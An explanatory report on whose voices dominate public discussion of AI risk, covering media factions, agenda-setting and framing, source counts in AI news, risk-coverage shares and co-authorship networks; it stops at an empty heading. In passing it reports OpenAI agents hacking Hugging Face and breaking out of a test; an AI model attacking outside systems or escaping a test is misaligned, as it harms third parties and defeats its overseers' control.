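# Who speaks for AI safety: the concentration of public voice and its effect on perceptions

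## Who speaks about AI risk and how a view reaches the public

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from biased hiring tools to human extinction, and few people can judge them first-hand. Most hear about them from company founders, scientists, campaigners, investors and politicians, usually through the news. Whose views have people heard when they decide whether AI is dangerous?

A common explanation for why people see AI as a threat is that they have heard a few famous people say so. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, wrote that the vast majority of Americans saw an existential threat in AI, "no doubt because a host of big names keep telling them". (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) For Meyer's explanation to be right, the big names would have to hold most of the public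 voice on the subject, and hearing them would have to change minds. Someone has public voice when reporters quote them, committees invite them, editors publish them or large numbers of people share their words in a discussion of AI risk before a general audience. Concentration is the degree to which a few people or bodies hold most of that voice; one measure is the share of all mentions that goes to the ten most-mentioned names.

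### The speakers

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide produced by the American broadcaster NPR in September 2026, offers a starting list of the factions. Effective accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with few restrictions, and expect it to advance medicine and raise living standards. The "tech right" shares their optimism and also wants American dominance over China. Its best-known voices are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the former White House adviser David Sacks. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has lately joined them in arguing against a slowdown. The populist right, led by figures such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, distrusts the companies that the tech right admires, and talks about jobs, child safety and corporate power.

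Safetyists fear that autonomous machines will cause a catastrophe. The most famous of them is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who used to work at Google. Effective altruists try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Their movement initially focused on global poverty, but many of its thinkers now put the risks of advanced AI first. AI ethics researchers concentrate on the harm AI systems already do through biased decisions, surveillance or the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a critical paper on language models, is a leading member of this group. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and catastrophic predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter in the way electricity and the internet have, and object to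 picturing it as a separate species.

These factions overlap. NPR's reporters distinguish effective altruists, who fund safety work, from safetyists, who do it and campaign for regulation. Yet they list Eliezer Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although he is a theorist and campaigner who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety non-profit. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared the community to play-doh, which takes the shape of whoever held it last, because people belong through what they worry about rather than by enrolling. The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. According to ITPro Today's 2023 guide *Doomsday to Utopia*, it used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The "AI safety community" now usually means the researchers, non-profits, funders and company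 staff whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, but many of its members would refuse to be called effective altruists.

A list of beliefs leaves out where the speakers work. Current and former staff of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, belong to several factions. On Texas Public Radio's list, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, appears with the tech right, Dario Amodei, who heads the rival lab Anthropic, with the effective altruists, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with the safetyists. Non-profits such as Yudkowsky's institute and the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark heads, employ people whose job is to warn about AI. Philanthropic funders, of which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the best known, speak less in their own name and pay for the work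 of others. University scientists are on every side of the debate. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has spent years calling their warnings overblown.

Other newsrooms grouped the people in the AI debate differently that month. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, republished from the New York Times, covers nineteen people, twelve under "executives" and seven under "politicians". It includes people whose views have shifted, who fit poorly into NPR's fixed categories of belief. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025 and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down. The article includes no spokesman for organised labour, though Senator Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as a tool of "oligarchs"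 that threatens working people, comes closest.

Journalists have sorted the debate into camps since at least the spring of 2023. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) appeared within days of an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed it. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* separated people who worry about the far future from people alarmed by the chatbots and fake videos already in circulation. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace, so some of the people giving the sharpest warnings also spoke for the largest companies.

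### From a view to an audience

A view about AI usually reaches the public through news coverage of an event. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Reporters choose who explains to readers what such an event means.

The best-known account of that choice is the political scientist W. Lance Bennett's *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), which proposed that journalists at the leading news organisations "index" the range of voices in their stories to the range of views in mainstream government debate. They look to prominent officials and to blocs with the power to affect the outcome, and pay little attention to isolated figures, even inside government. Outsiders get in mostly through protests or law-breaking,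 which puts them in a bad light. Bennett tested the idea on four years of New York Times coverage of American funding for the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels, but his most telling evidence is an exchange with the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw. When Bennett pressed him on why El Salvador had dropped out of the news, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent on the matter.

Bennett thought the habit was often defensible because voters elect officials and not pundits, but he made an exception for cases where official debate excludes a stable majority of the public. The defence is weaker when the powerful actors are company heads, whom nobody elected. Applying indexing to them extends his hypothesis, but the extension is natural because the executives of the frontier labs decide much of what happens next. If it holds, coverage should widen when Amodei and Huang argue in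 public, and critics without an executive or a senator on their side should struggle to be heard. The New York Times map is consistent with this. It includes present harms through senators such as Dick Durbin, who has pushed a bill on sexual deepfakes, but it includes no AI ethics researchers. One map is thin evidence, and the habit may be specific to the United States. *Unamerican Views*, which compares how the elite press in the United States, Italy, France and Pakistan covered the attacks of 11 September 2001, concludes that indexing does not hold outside America, where national interest and journalistic culture do more to explain the coverage.

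News agencies then spread that choice to many outlets. In September 2026 the French agency AFP wrote a guide to the factions, which The Standard in Hong Kong ran as *Doomers and boosters*. Africanews ran the same sentences, with Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Yudkowsky in the same order, under a title that clearly belongs to another story, *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AFP's guide describes doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle of large companies, but it leaves out AI ethics, so neither outlet's readers learned from it that such a camp exists.

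Sharing on social media spreads the story further and favours short labels over arguments. The Straits Times' *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* says ordinary readers can no longer keep up with terms like "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI) or "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster). "Doomer" needs no explanation, and Sacks has turned it into the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". When politicians take up a story, they create more coverage. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack as part of a formal probe, which is itself news and gives reporters new people to quote.

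### Agendas, frames and worry

Agenda-setting is one of several effects that communication researchers think news coverage may have on an audience. It is the effect on which issues people think are important. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the content of the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. For major stories, the emphasis the media gave each issue correlated with the emphasis voters gave it at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. The voters do not seem to have simply followed news about their own candidate or party, since in 18 of 24 comparisons their priorities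 were closer to the news as a whole.

McCombs and Shaw cautioned that a correlation between a town and its newspapers proves nothing about any one reader. But they thought it more plausible that the voters had followed the media than the reverse, because none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill. They also found that the outlets agreed closely on the major stories, and attributed much of that agreement to the wire services. They summarized the effect in the words of an earlier writer, Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

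Framing is the effect of how a text presents an issue on how people understand it. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount in *Agenda-Setting Research* that the older field of agenda-setting moved towards framing when its researchers began to ask which attributes of an issue the news made prominent. In Robert Entman's standard 1993 definition, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A safetyist frame for AI might be that machines may escape control because companies are racing each other, that the companies are gambling with other people's lives, and that they should be slowed down. An AI ethics frame starts with a wrongful arrest or a rejected job application and ends with accountability for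 whoever deployed the system.

In *Framing*, a Danish translation of the 1993 article, Entman (2015) uses an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to illustrate how wording affects people's choices. They told participants that a disease would kill 600 people. Participants could choose a programme that would save 200 for certain or one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky instead said that 400 would die under the same option, only 22 percent chose it.

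Entman's other example, the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, bears more closely on concentration. Elites argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside that argument, so journalists did not find it newsworthy. Without publicity, it won few followers and so put no pressure on elites to widen the argument. Something similar could happen with AI. The New York Times map arranges its executives from "slow down" to "speed up", and someone who objects that a facial recognition system misidentifies people has no natural place on that line. Whether such a frame influences readers is a separate question. De Vreese, in *News framing*, distinguishes frame-building, how frames emerge, from frame-setting, how they interact with what the audience already believes. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show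 that it influenced any reader.

Concern and salience also need keeping apart. Concern is how worried people say they are when somebody asks them. Salience, in the sense that matters for opinion polls, is how high they rank the issue against others. (Entman uses the word differently, for the prominence of a point within a text.) Pollsters usually measure salience by asking for the most important problem facing the country, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed why the answers mislead. An issue is important to the extent that a person gives it weight. It is a problem to the extent that what the person wants differs from what the person gets. For person *i* and issue *j*, Wlezien multiplies the two:

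important problem = *b*<sub>ij</sub> × |*S*<sub>ij</sub> − *Q*<sub>j</sub>|

Here *b* is the weight, *S* is the position the person wants, and *Q* is the actual policy or outcome. He also allows an exponent on the gap between *S* and *Q*. The most important problem is the issue with the highest score.

Suppose someone gives AI a weight of 0.2 and the economy 0.5, and sees a gap of 5 on AI and 1 on the economy. Multiplying weight by gap gives AI a score of 1.0 and the economy 0.5, so the person names AI as the most important problem. If a recession then widens the economic gap to 4, the economy scores 2.0 and the person names it instead, though neither AI nor their view of it has changed. Wlezien found that mentions of the economy in American polls from 1973 to 2000 rose as the economic indicators worsened. Rewording the question does not help much, since Jennings and Wlezien (2011) report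 in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* that people give almost the same answers when asked for the most important "issue" instead of "problem". A poll in which most people worry about AI can therefore be accurate even if hardly anyone names AI as the top problem in another accurate poll.

### Two claims about dominance

Complaints about who speaks for AI risk tend to conflate the claim that industry dominates coverage of AI with the claim that a single school of thought, made up of people who fear existential risk, dominates discussion of AI's dangers. The heads of some frontier labs belong to both groups, which is probably why people conflate the claims, but other speakers belong to only one.

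| Speaker | Works in the AI industry | Warns of catastrophe from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Jensen Huang | Yes | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No | Yes |
| Timnit Gebru | No | No |

The claims about industry and existential risk are separate, since a newspaper that quoted only Huang would support the first and refute the second, and one that quoted only Yudkowsky would do the reverse. Merging them also matters when people argue about AI risk. The Standard reports that accelerationists accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. This is somewhat plausible when aimed at a lab founder who asks for rules, but hardly plausible when aimed at Yudkowsky, who has no lab to protect and has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

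To test the claim about industry, a researcher would take a large sample of all AI stories, including product launches and earnings reports, and record the employer of every person, or the name of every organization, quoted or cited. Some sources would be hard to classify. Hinton, for example, is a university scientist who spent years at Google, and the result depends on whether he is counted under academia or industry. The count also needs a baseline, because some events give reporters good reason to quote a particular company. When OpenAI's own agents break out of a test, a high share of quotes from OpenAI that week does not show that others are being heard less.

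Testing the claim about existential risk requires a narrower sample, limited to stories about danger, and a reading of each passage for the danger it describes and the remedy it proposes. It also requires a comparison with expert opinion. Coverage full of extinction fears would reflect the field accurately if most AI researchers shared those fears, but would suggest that a minority had a disproportionate share of the public voice if few did. Neither count could establish whether Meyer's "no doubt" is justified. That would take surveys that track opinion as coverage changes, or experiments that give some people one warning, others a different warning and the rest none, then ask everyone how worried they are.

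## Who is quoted in the news: counts of sources

To measure whose views appear in AI news, researchers use content analysis, in which they apply the same written rules to every article and count the results. In the counts published so far, people from companies are the largest group of sources in AI stories. The size of that group differs considerably between counts, partly because the researchers counted different things.

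### How a content analysis works

For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) took articles that a news database lists under artificial intelligence from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, all published in the year to June 2022. They kept the 208 that discussed AI in the title or the first paragraph. A looser rule would have included stories where AI is a side issue, and with them executives who were in the news for other reasons.

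Coders then read each article and record the items listed in a written scheme. Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students fill in 40 variables, including the kinds of people each article cited and whether any of them had a stake in the AI product under discussion. The scheme has to specify in advance how to classify people like Hinton, who have worked for both universities and companies.

Coders also have to agree with each other, since otherwise the numbers reflect who did the reading. Two or more of them classify the same articles separately and compare results. Raw agreement flatters them because even guessers agree some of the time, so researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which for simple categories is

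α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the coders disagree and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would disagree by chance. Suppose two coders label 100 sources as industry or not, and disagree about 10. If half of the sources come from industry, chance alone would produce disagreement about 50 percent of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80, a common threshold for reliable coding. If 90 percent come from industry, chance disagreement falls to 18 percent, and the same 10 disputes give an alpha of only 0.44. The students who worked for Vicsek and colleagues generally scored above 0.80. A high alpha shows that coders applied the rules consistently, though the rules themselves may still be poor.

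The choice of what to count causes the most confusion. If an article quotes three executives and one professor, counting by source gives industry 75 percent and academia 25 percent, while counting by article gives each 100 percent because the article quotes at least one of each. By-article percentages can therefore add up to far more than 100. Comparing a by-article figure from one country with a by-source figure from another makes industry look more dominant in the first country, even when only the counting method differs.

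### Industry's share

The best-known count, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), covers eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream outlets in the United Kingdom. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's announcement of the results, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share of academics and six times that of government. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles.

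The announcement describes the 33 percent as a share of articles, but a follow-up factsheet from the same team and the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* both describe it as a share of unique sources, which is probably right. If so, two-thirds of British reporters' sources worked outside industry. "Dominated by industry" fairly describes the articles' subjects, but "led by industry" would be a more accurate description of their sources.

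*Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024) applied the British design to Indonesia and found a higher share of business sources. It counted 1,025 sources in 777 articles that five leading news sites published between January and June 2024. Business supplied 55.6 percent of the sources, government 16.4 percent and academics 13 percent. With an average of about 1.3 sources per article, many articles probably had only one, and such articles usually present only that source's view. Tuasikal worries that promotional messages were passing as journalism. The coverage also centred on industry, with 58.9 percent of articles discussing the AI industry itself, 23.5 percent the effects of AI on society and labour, and 16.2 percent misuse and regulation.

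The highest share of industry sources comes from a study of the New York Times. The New Protagonist Network, a project on whose voices shape the debate about technology, examined the newspaper's AI coverage from January to March 2024. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports that 67 percent of the people quoted and 61 percent of those mentioned worked in the commercial technology industry. *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat's longer account of the study, reports that civil society organisations accounted for 6 percent of the people quoted and 3.5 percent of those mentioned. The remaining people quoted, about 27 percent, came from governments, universities and elsewhere.

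Barakat also looked at how reporters introduced people. Industry figures tended to be called "AI experts", while a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was called an "outside expert". One article named its industry insiders but referred to the other side only as "civil society groups and academics". These readings rest on chosen examples and are harder to check than the percentages. The percentages are also limited, because they cover only three months. Musk and Sam Altman were among the people the newspaper covered most, but Musk sued OpenAI during those months, and no newspaper could have reported the lawsuit without naming them.

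| Coverage | What the percentages count | Industry | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | Academics 17% |
| Five Indonesian sites, January to June 2024 | Sources | 55.6% | Government 16.4%, academics 13% |
| New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Civil society 6% |
| Three US dailies, July 2021 to June 2022 | Articles citing at least one | 75% | Experts outside companies 64%, government 17%, activists 4% |

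The last row, from Vicsek and colleagues' data, is in some ways the weakest evidence of industry dominance, although it looks like the strongest. Company people appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, experts without a company tie in 134, and activists in eight, so most readers of these papers encountered both of the first two groups.

None of the studies gives a baseline for how often industry should be quoted, and much AI news is business news. The British figures are a little reassuring, since industry prompted nearly 60 percent of the articles but supplied only a third of the sources. The missing baseline matters least for civil society, because it is hard to think of a mix of stories about a technology with contested social effects in which only 4 percent should include activists.

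### A few scholars get most of the mentions

The share of sources from industry doesn't show how many different people are quoted, so measuring concentration requires counting individuals. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) did this for academics in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. They used Google Scholar profiles to find the 150 most cited AI researchers with university email addresses in the United Kingdom and the 150 most cited in the United States, then dropped one UK researcher whose data were unreliable. They searched 34 major British and 80 major American outlets for articles from 1980 to September 2019 that mentioned each name alongside words such as "machine learning".

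The ten most-mentioned scholars took 76.9 percent of all mentions in the British sample and 70.0 percent in the American one. Dividing each share by the number of people who held it shows how many times more mentions an average top-ten scholar received than an average scholar outside the ten:

UK: (76.9 ÷ 10) ÷ (23.1 ÷ 139) ≈ 46

US: (70.0 ÷ 10) ÷ (30.0 ÷ 140) ≈ 33

Much of the gap comes from scholars whom the press never mentioned, 92 in Britain and 84 in America. Among those it did mention, a scholar in the top ten still had about 16 times as many mentions as one outside the top ten in Britain, and about 13 times as many in America.

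Fame is uneven in most fields, so it helps to compare these ratios with those for academic citations. The ten most cited scholars held 27.4 percent of citations in the British sample and 20.2 percent in the American one, and the same division gives ratios of about 5 and 3.5. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between news mentions and citations, because the scholars were all chosen for being highly cited, which narrows the differences in their citations. Even so, the press concentrated its attention far more than the researchers' colleagues did, and on different people. The ten most cited scholars received only 7.5 percent of news mentions in Britain and 3.6 percent in America.

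Researchers with paid jobs at for-profit firms made up 13 percent of the British sample and 19 percent of the American, but received 56.6 and 71.9 percent of the mentions. Brennen and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary a great deal from case to case, to separate the effect of industry ties from the effects of citations, career length, gender and discipline. They estimated that researchers with industry ties received 34.6 times as many mentions as those without in Britain, and 20.6 times as many in America.

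Those multiples are uncertain. Simple averages from the same data give about 8 times for Britain and 11 for America. The model's estimates are also imprecise. If the reported standard errors are on the logarithmic scale, as is usual, the British figure could plausibly be between 11 and 108. Causation may run the other way, as Brennen and colleagues acknowledge, since companies like to hire famous professors. A British journalist complained to them that every academic in the field ended up working at DeepMind. The categories had become hard to separate. For example, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had an academic email address on his own profile.

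The interviews with 17 British technology journalists help explain why the same people are quoted repeatedly. Reporters are short of time, a new source may not give a usable quote, and company press offices do much of the reporters' work for them. One journalist said it was typical of the trade, especially broadcasting, to find somebody with a plausible manner and stick with them, perhaps for too long. Some reporters admitted to copying quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so a scholar who is quoted once is likely to be quoted again without speaking to a reporter.

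Canadian news coverage of AI also concentrated on a small group of people. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, studied newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists who wrote it. Yoshua Bengio was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often than he and a few other Canadian experts did. The most-cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and social scientists were conspicuously absent.

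Dandurand and colleagues classed Bengio and Hinton as "pro-AI" experts with a professional stake in the technology's success. Within months of the end of their project, the two men were among the world's most prominent people warning against AI. Bengio signed the pause letter of March 2023, and Dandurand and colleagues objected to that too, arguing that the letter's alarm about the distant future overshadowed documented harms such as racism and worker exploitation. Their complaint about what Bengio told the public had reversed, but they still objected that he got too much of the public's attention. Hawking's place at the head of the critics is also odd, because his best-known remark about AI was that it could end the human race, and an AI ethics researcher would not have counted him as one of theirs.

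### Sources and tone

Reporters can quote people to disagree with them, so anyone who claims that industry's share of quotes gives it a matching share of influence has to show that the articles lean the way their sources do.

Vicsek and colleagues come closest to testing how sources relate to coverage. They coded whether each article mainly stressed the benefits of AI or its costs, and compared that with whom it cited. Of the 52 articles that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent mainly stressed benefits. The share was 46 percent for articles that cited both invested and other sources, and 12 percent for the 41 articles with no invested source. The study counts university researchers as invested if they are building the product, which is sensible because researchers tend to favor their own inventions. Seven of the eight articles that cited an activist mainly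 stressed costs.

The pattern is strong, but it does not show that the sources produced the tone, because an article's topic affects both. A reporter writing about a hospital's new scanner calls the people who built it, while one writing about police surveillance calls an activist. Some reporters also disagreed with their sources. Costs still dominated in 21 percent of the articles that cited only invested people, and on a close reading Vicsek and colleagues found the journalists voicing their own objections. The share was 38 percent at the New York Times and 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal.

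Extravagant praise was rare in all three newspapers. Articles that focused on AI's failure to live up to earlier promises outnumbered those with grand predictions, which mostly came in a sentence or two from people selling a product. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes another analysis of elite newspapers, which covered the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023 and also found the coverage more critical than scholars had assumed. A newspaper can therefore quote industry more than any other group without being especially friendly to it.

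### Does existential risk dominate by volume?

Testing the claim that one school of thought dominates talk of AI's dangers requires a count of the dangers mentioned. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide the largest such count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected links to English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, kept only those from national news outlets, and managed to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to identify the articles that reported negative effects of AI, summarize each effect and sort the summaries into categories. It identified 16,312 such articles. One article can report several harms, so the percentages for the categories can add up to more than 100%.

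| Category of risk | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, economy, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of human contact) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, toxic or dangerous content) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI) | 7.2% |
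| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of the articles that reported any harm, and in under 3 percent of all the AI articles in the sample, so it was far from dominating coverage by volume. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0 percent of the articles reporting harms and privacy in 13.6 percent, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. The highest regional figure for existential risk was 9.0 percent, in Europe and the Middle East.

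To check how well GPT-4o sorted the summaries, two of the authors first coded 1,060 of them by hand, agreeing almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. GPT-4o matched their coding much less closely, with an average F1 score of 0.60 out of 1. F1 combines recall, the share of true cases a classifier finds, with precision, the share of its finds that are right. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only categories where recall was at least 0.70, and acknowledged that precision for some of those was in the low to mid 0.60s.

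A rough correction for the model's errors multiplies the measured share by precision and divides it by recall. With a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.70, the share for the existential category would fall from 7.2 to 6.2 percent. If every article the model flagged was correctly flagged but it missed 30 percent of the real cases, the share would rise to 10.3 percent. Both figures are far below the shares for the societal and legal categories.

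*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study by the same team, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o performed much better than in the team's other study, with an F1 of 0.90. The domain closest to existential risk, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", appeared in 20.0 percent of American articles. That domain also includes ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily, so existential risk appeared in at most 20 percent of American articles and probably well below that. Socioeconomic and environmental harms (37.3 percent) and misuse by malicious actors (31.1 percent) were both considerably more common in the American coverage.

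The American newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues read by hand show the same pattern for the year before ChatGPT. A quarter of them raised bias, marginalization or inequality, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Just eight cited an activist, so the concerns of the AI ethics community appeared far more often than its campaigners did, presumably through researchers, former employees and the journalists themselves. A count of the people quoted will therefore show a school of thought getting less of a hearing than a count of the subjects covered.

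Volume is also a rough measure of prominence. Allaham and colleagues give a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a paragraph near the end of a business report. Averaging over 34 months hides any change in the weeks around an event like the pause letter, which is when Dandurand and colleagues say present harms got crowded out. Both studies also lean towards free websites, because the team could not download articles behind paywalls or sign-up pages. They retrieved about 26 percent of the articles they wanted for the global study and under 18 percent for the six-country study. Much of what the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal publish is behind a paywall. If such papers gave extinction much more room than free sites did, these counts would not show it.

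### Left, right and the same risk

Readers of different outlets may hear about different dangers even if the totals look balanced. In the 2018 British study, right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets stressed ethics and discrimination. Allaham and colleagues grouped 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets by Media Bias Fact Check's political ratings and found a less clear division.

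| Risk domain | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Discrimination took up a larger share of the coverage on the right than on the left, though most people would guess it is a concern of the left. The examples explain this, because each side wrote about different kinds of discrimination. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color and about Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested while she was eight months pregnant because a facial recognition system had matched her to a carjacker. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting the American founders as people of color and about chatbots that had learned from Wikipedia to favor the left. Coders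 put all of these in the same category, although the two audiences would hardly recognize each other's grievance.

In the global study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-biased ones. In the American sample, right-leaning outlets covering the safety of AI systems focused on loss of control and mass death, while left-leaning outlets focused on systems that did not work properly. Right-leaning outlets published only 5.8 percent of the American articles, or about 460, so a few busy websites could shift the group's results. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that extinction fears reach the public mainly through liberal newspapers.

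### The counts stop before the present debate

The newest published count of sources, by Vicsek and colleagues, covers articles from 2021 and 2022. The most recent coverage in any of the sourcing studies is Indonesian, from June 2024, and the risk counts end that October. No count is known for coverage from 2025 or 2026, or for television, podcasts or YouTube, where a single guest may talk for two hours to millions of people. The available evidence on who gets quoted on AI therefore predates OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the calls by company heads for a slower pace, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 over the danger. It also comes mostly from newspapers and news websites, and relies heavily on three expensive American ones.

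Critics outside industry still seem to get press coverage. The AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, keeps a list of its press appearances, which includes *AI race with China risks ‘a race to the bottom’, expert warns*. On 3 September 2026 it lists the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, in the New York Times, on AI companies' failure to follow safety practices from other industries, and on the television programme *Amanpour and Company*. The list proves little about how much coverage the average critic gets, though, because it records only the institute's successes.

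Newer counts would need a better category than "industry", which in the older studies mostly meant people with something to sell. If a reporter quoted Dario Amodei asking for a slower pace and Jensen Huang rejecting one, a coder using the old rules would correctly record two industry sources but miss that the article set out the main dispute in the field. Khlaaf presents the opposite problem because she left OpenAI in 2021 and could count as either a former employee or civil society. Recording what each person says about the danger, as well as who employs them, would deal with both cases. It would also take much more reading, which may be why nobody seems to have done it on a large scale. Software could do part of the work. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* describes Unheard, a project that uses AI to audit whom news organizations quote.

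## Who works with whom: studies of the research community

Five safety researchers who trained together, read the same forum and write papers with each other may give a reporter only one or two independent opinions, but a count of news sources treats them as five separate voices. Several researchers have tried to find out how closely the people who study AI's dangers work together, and how separate they are from the people who study the harm AI already does.

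### Two networks of co-authors

The largest body of evidence comes from co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, recorded who had written papers with whom at twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. This narrowed the set to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

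Roytburg and Miller needed the model because the keywords let in too many irrelevant papers. In a trial on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. The model did better. Two people rechecked 120 of its decisions, and Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. That figure is mislabelled, because kappa should subtract agreement by chance and 0.925 is exactly 111 out of 120, the raw agreement.

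Each paper then received a score:

score = safety keywords matched ÷ (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

A paper with a score of 1 is "pure" safety, one with a score of 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
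| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The study measured separation by homophily, the share of ties that stay within a group, where two people have a tie if they have written a paper together. It excluded everyone with only one paper. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1 percent of all ties stayed within safety or within ethics, compared with 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties. The figures for each group are lower because a tie between the groups counts against both of them, but only once in the total.

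Some homophily would arise by chance, so Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of random network. In one, they kept every tie and reassigned the labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors and drew new ties at random. They ran each version 1,000 times, and hardly any run came near the real figure. Judging by their numbers, homophily would be about 51 percent if authors chose co-authors without regard to field, so researchers work within their own field far more than chance predicts.

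### How 83 percent fits with half of the authors being mixed

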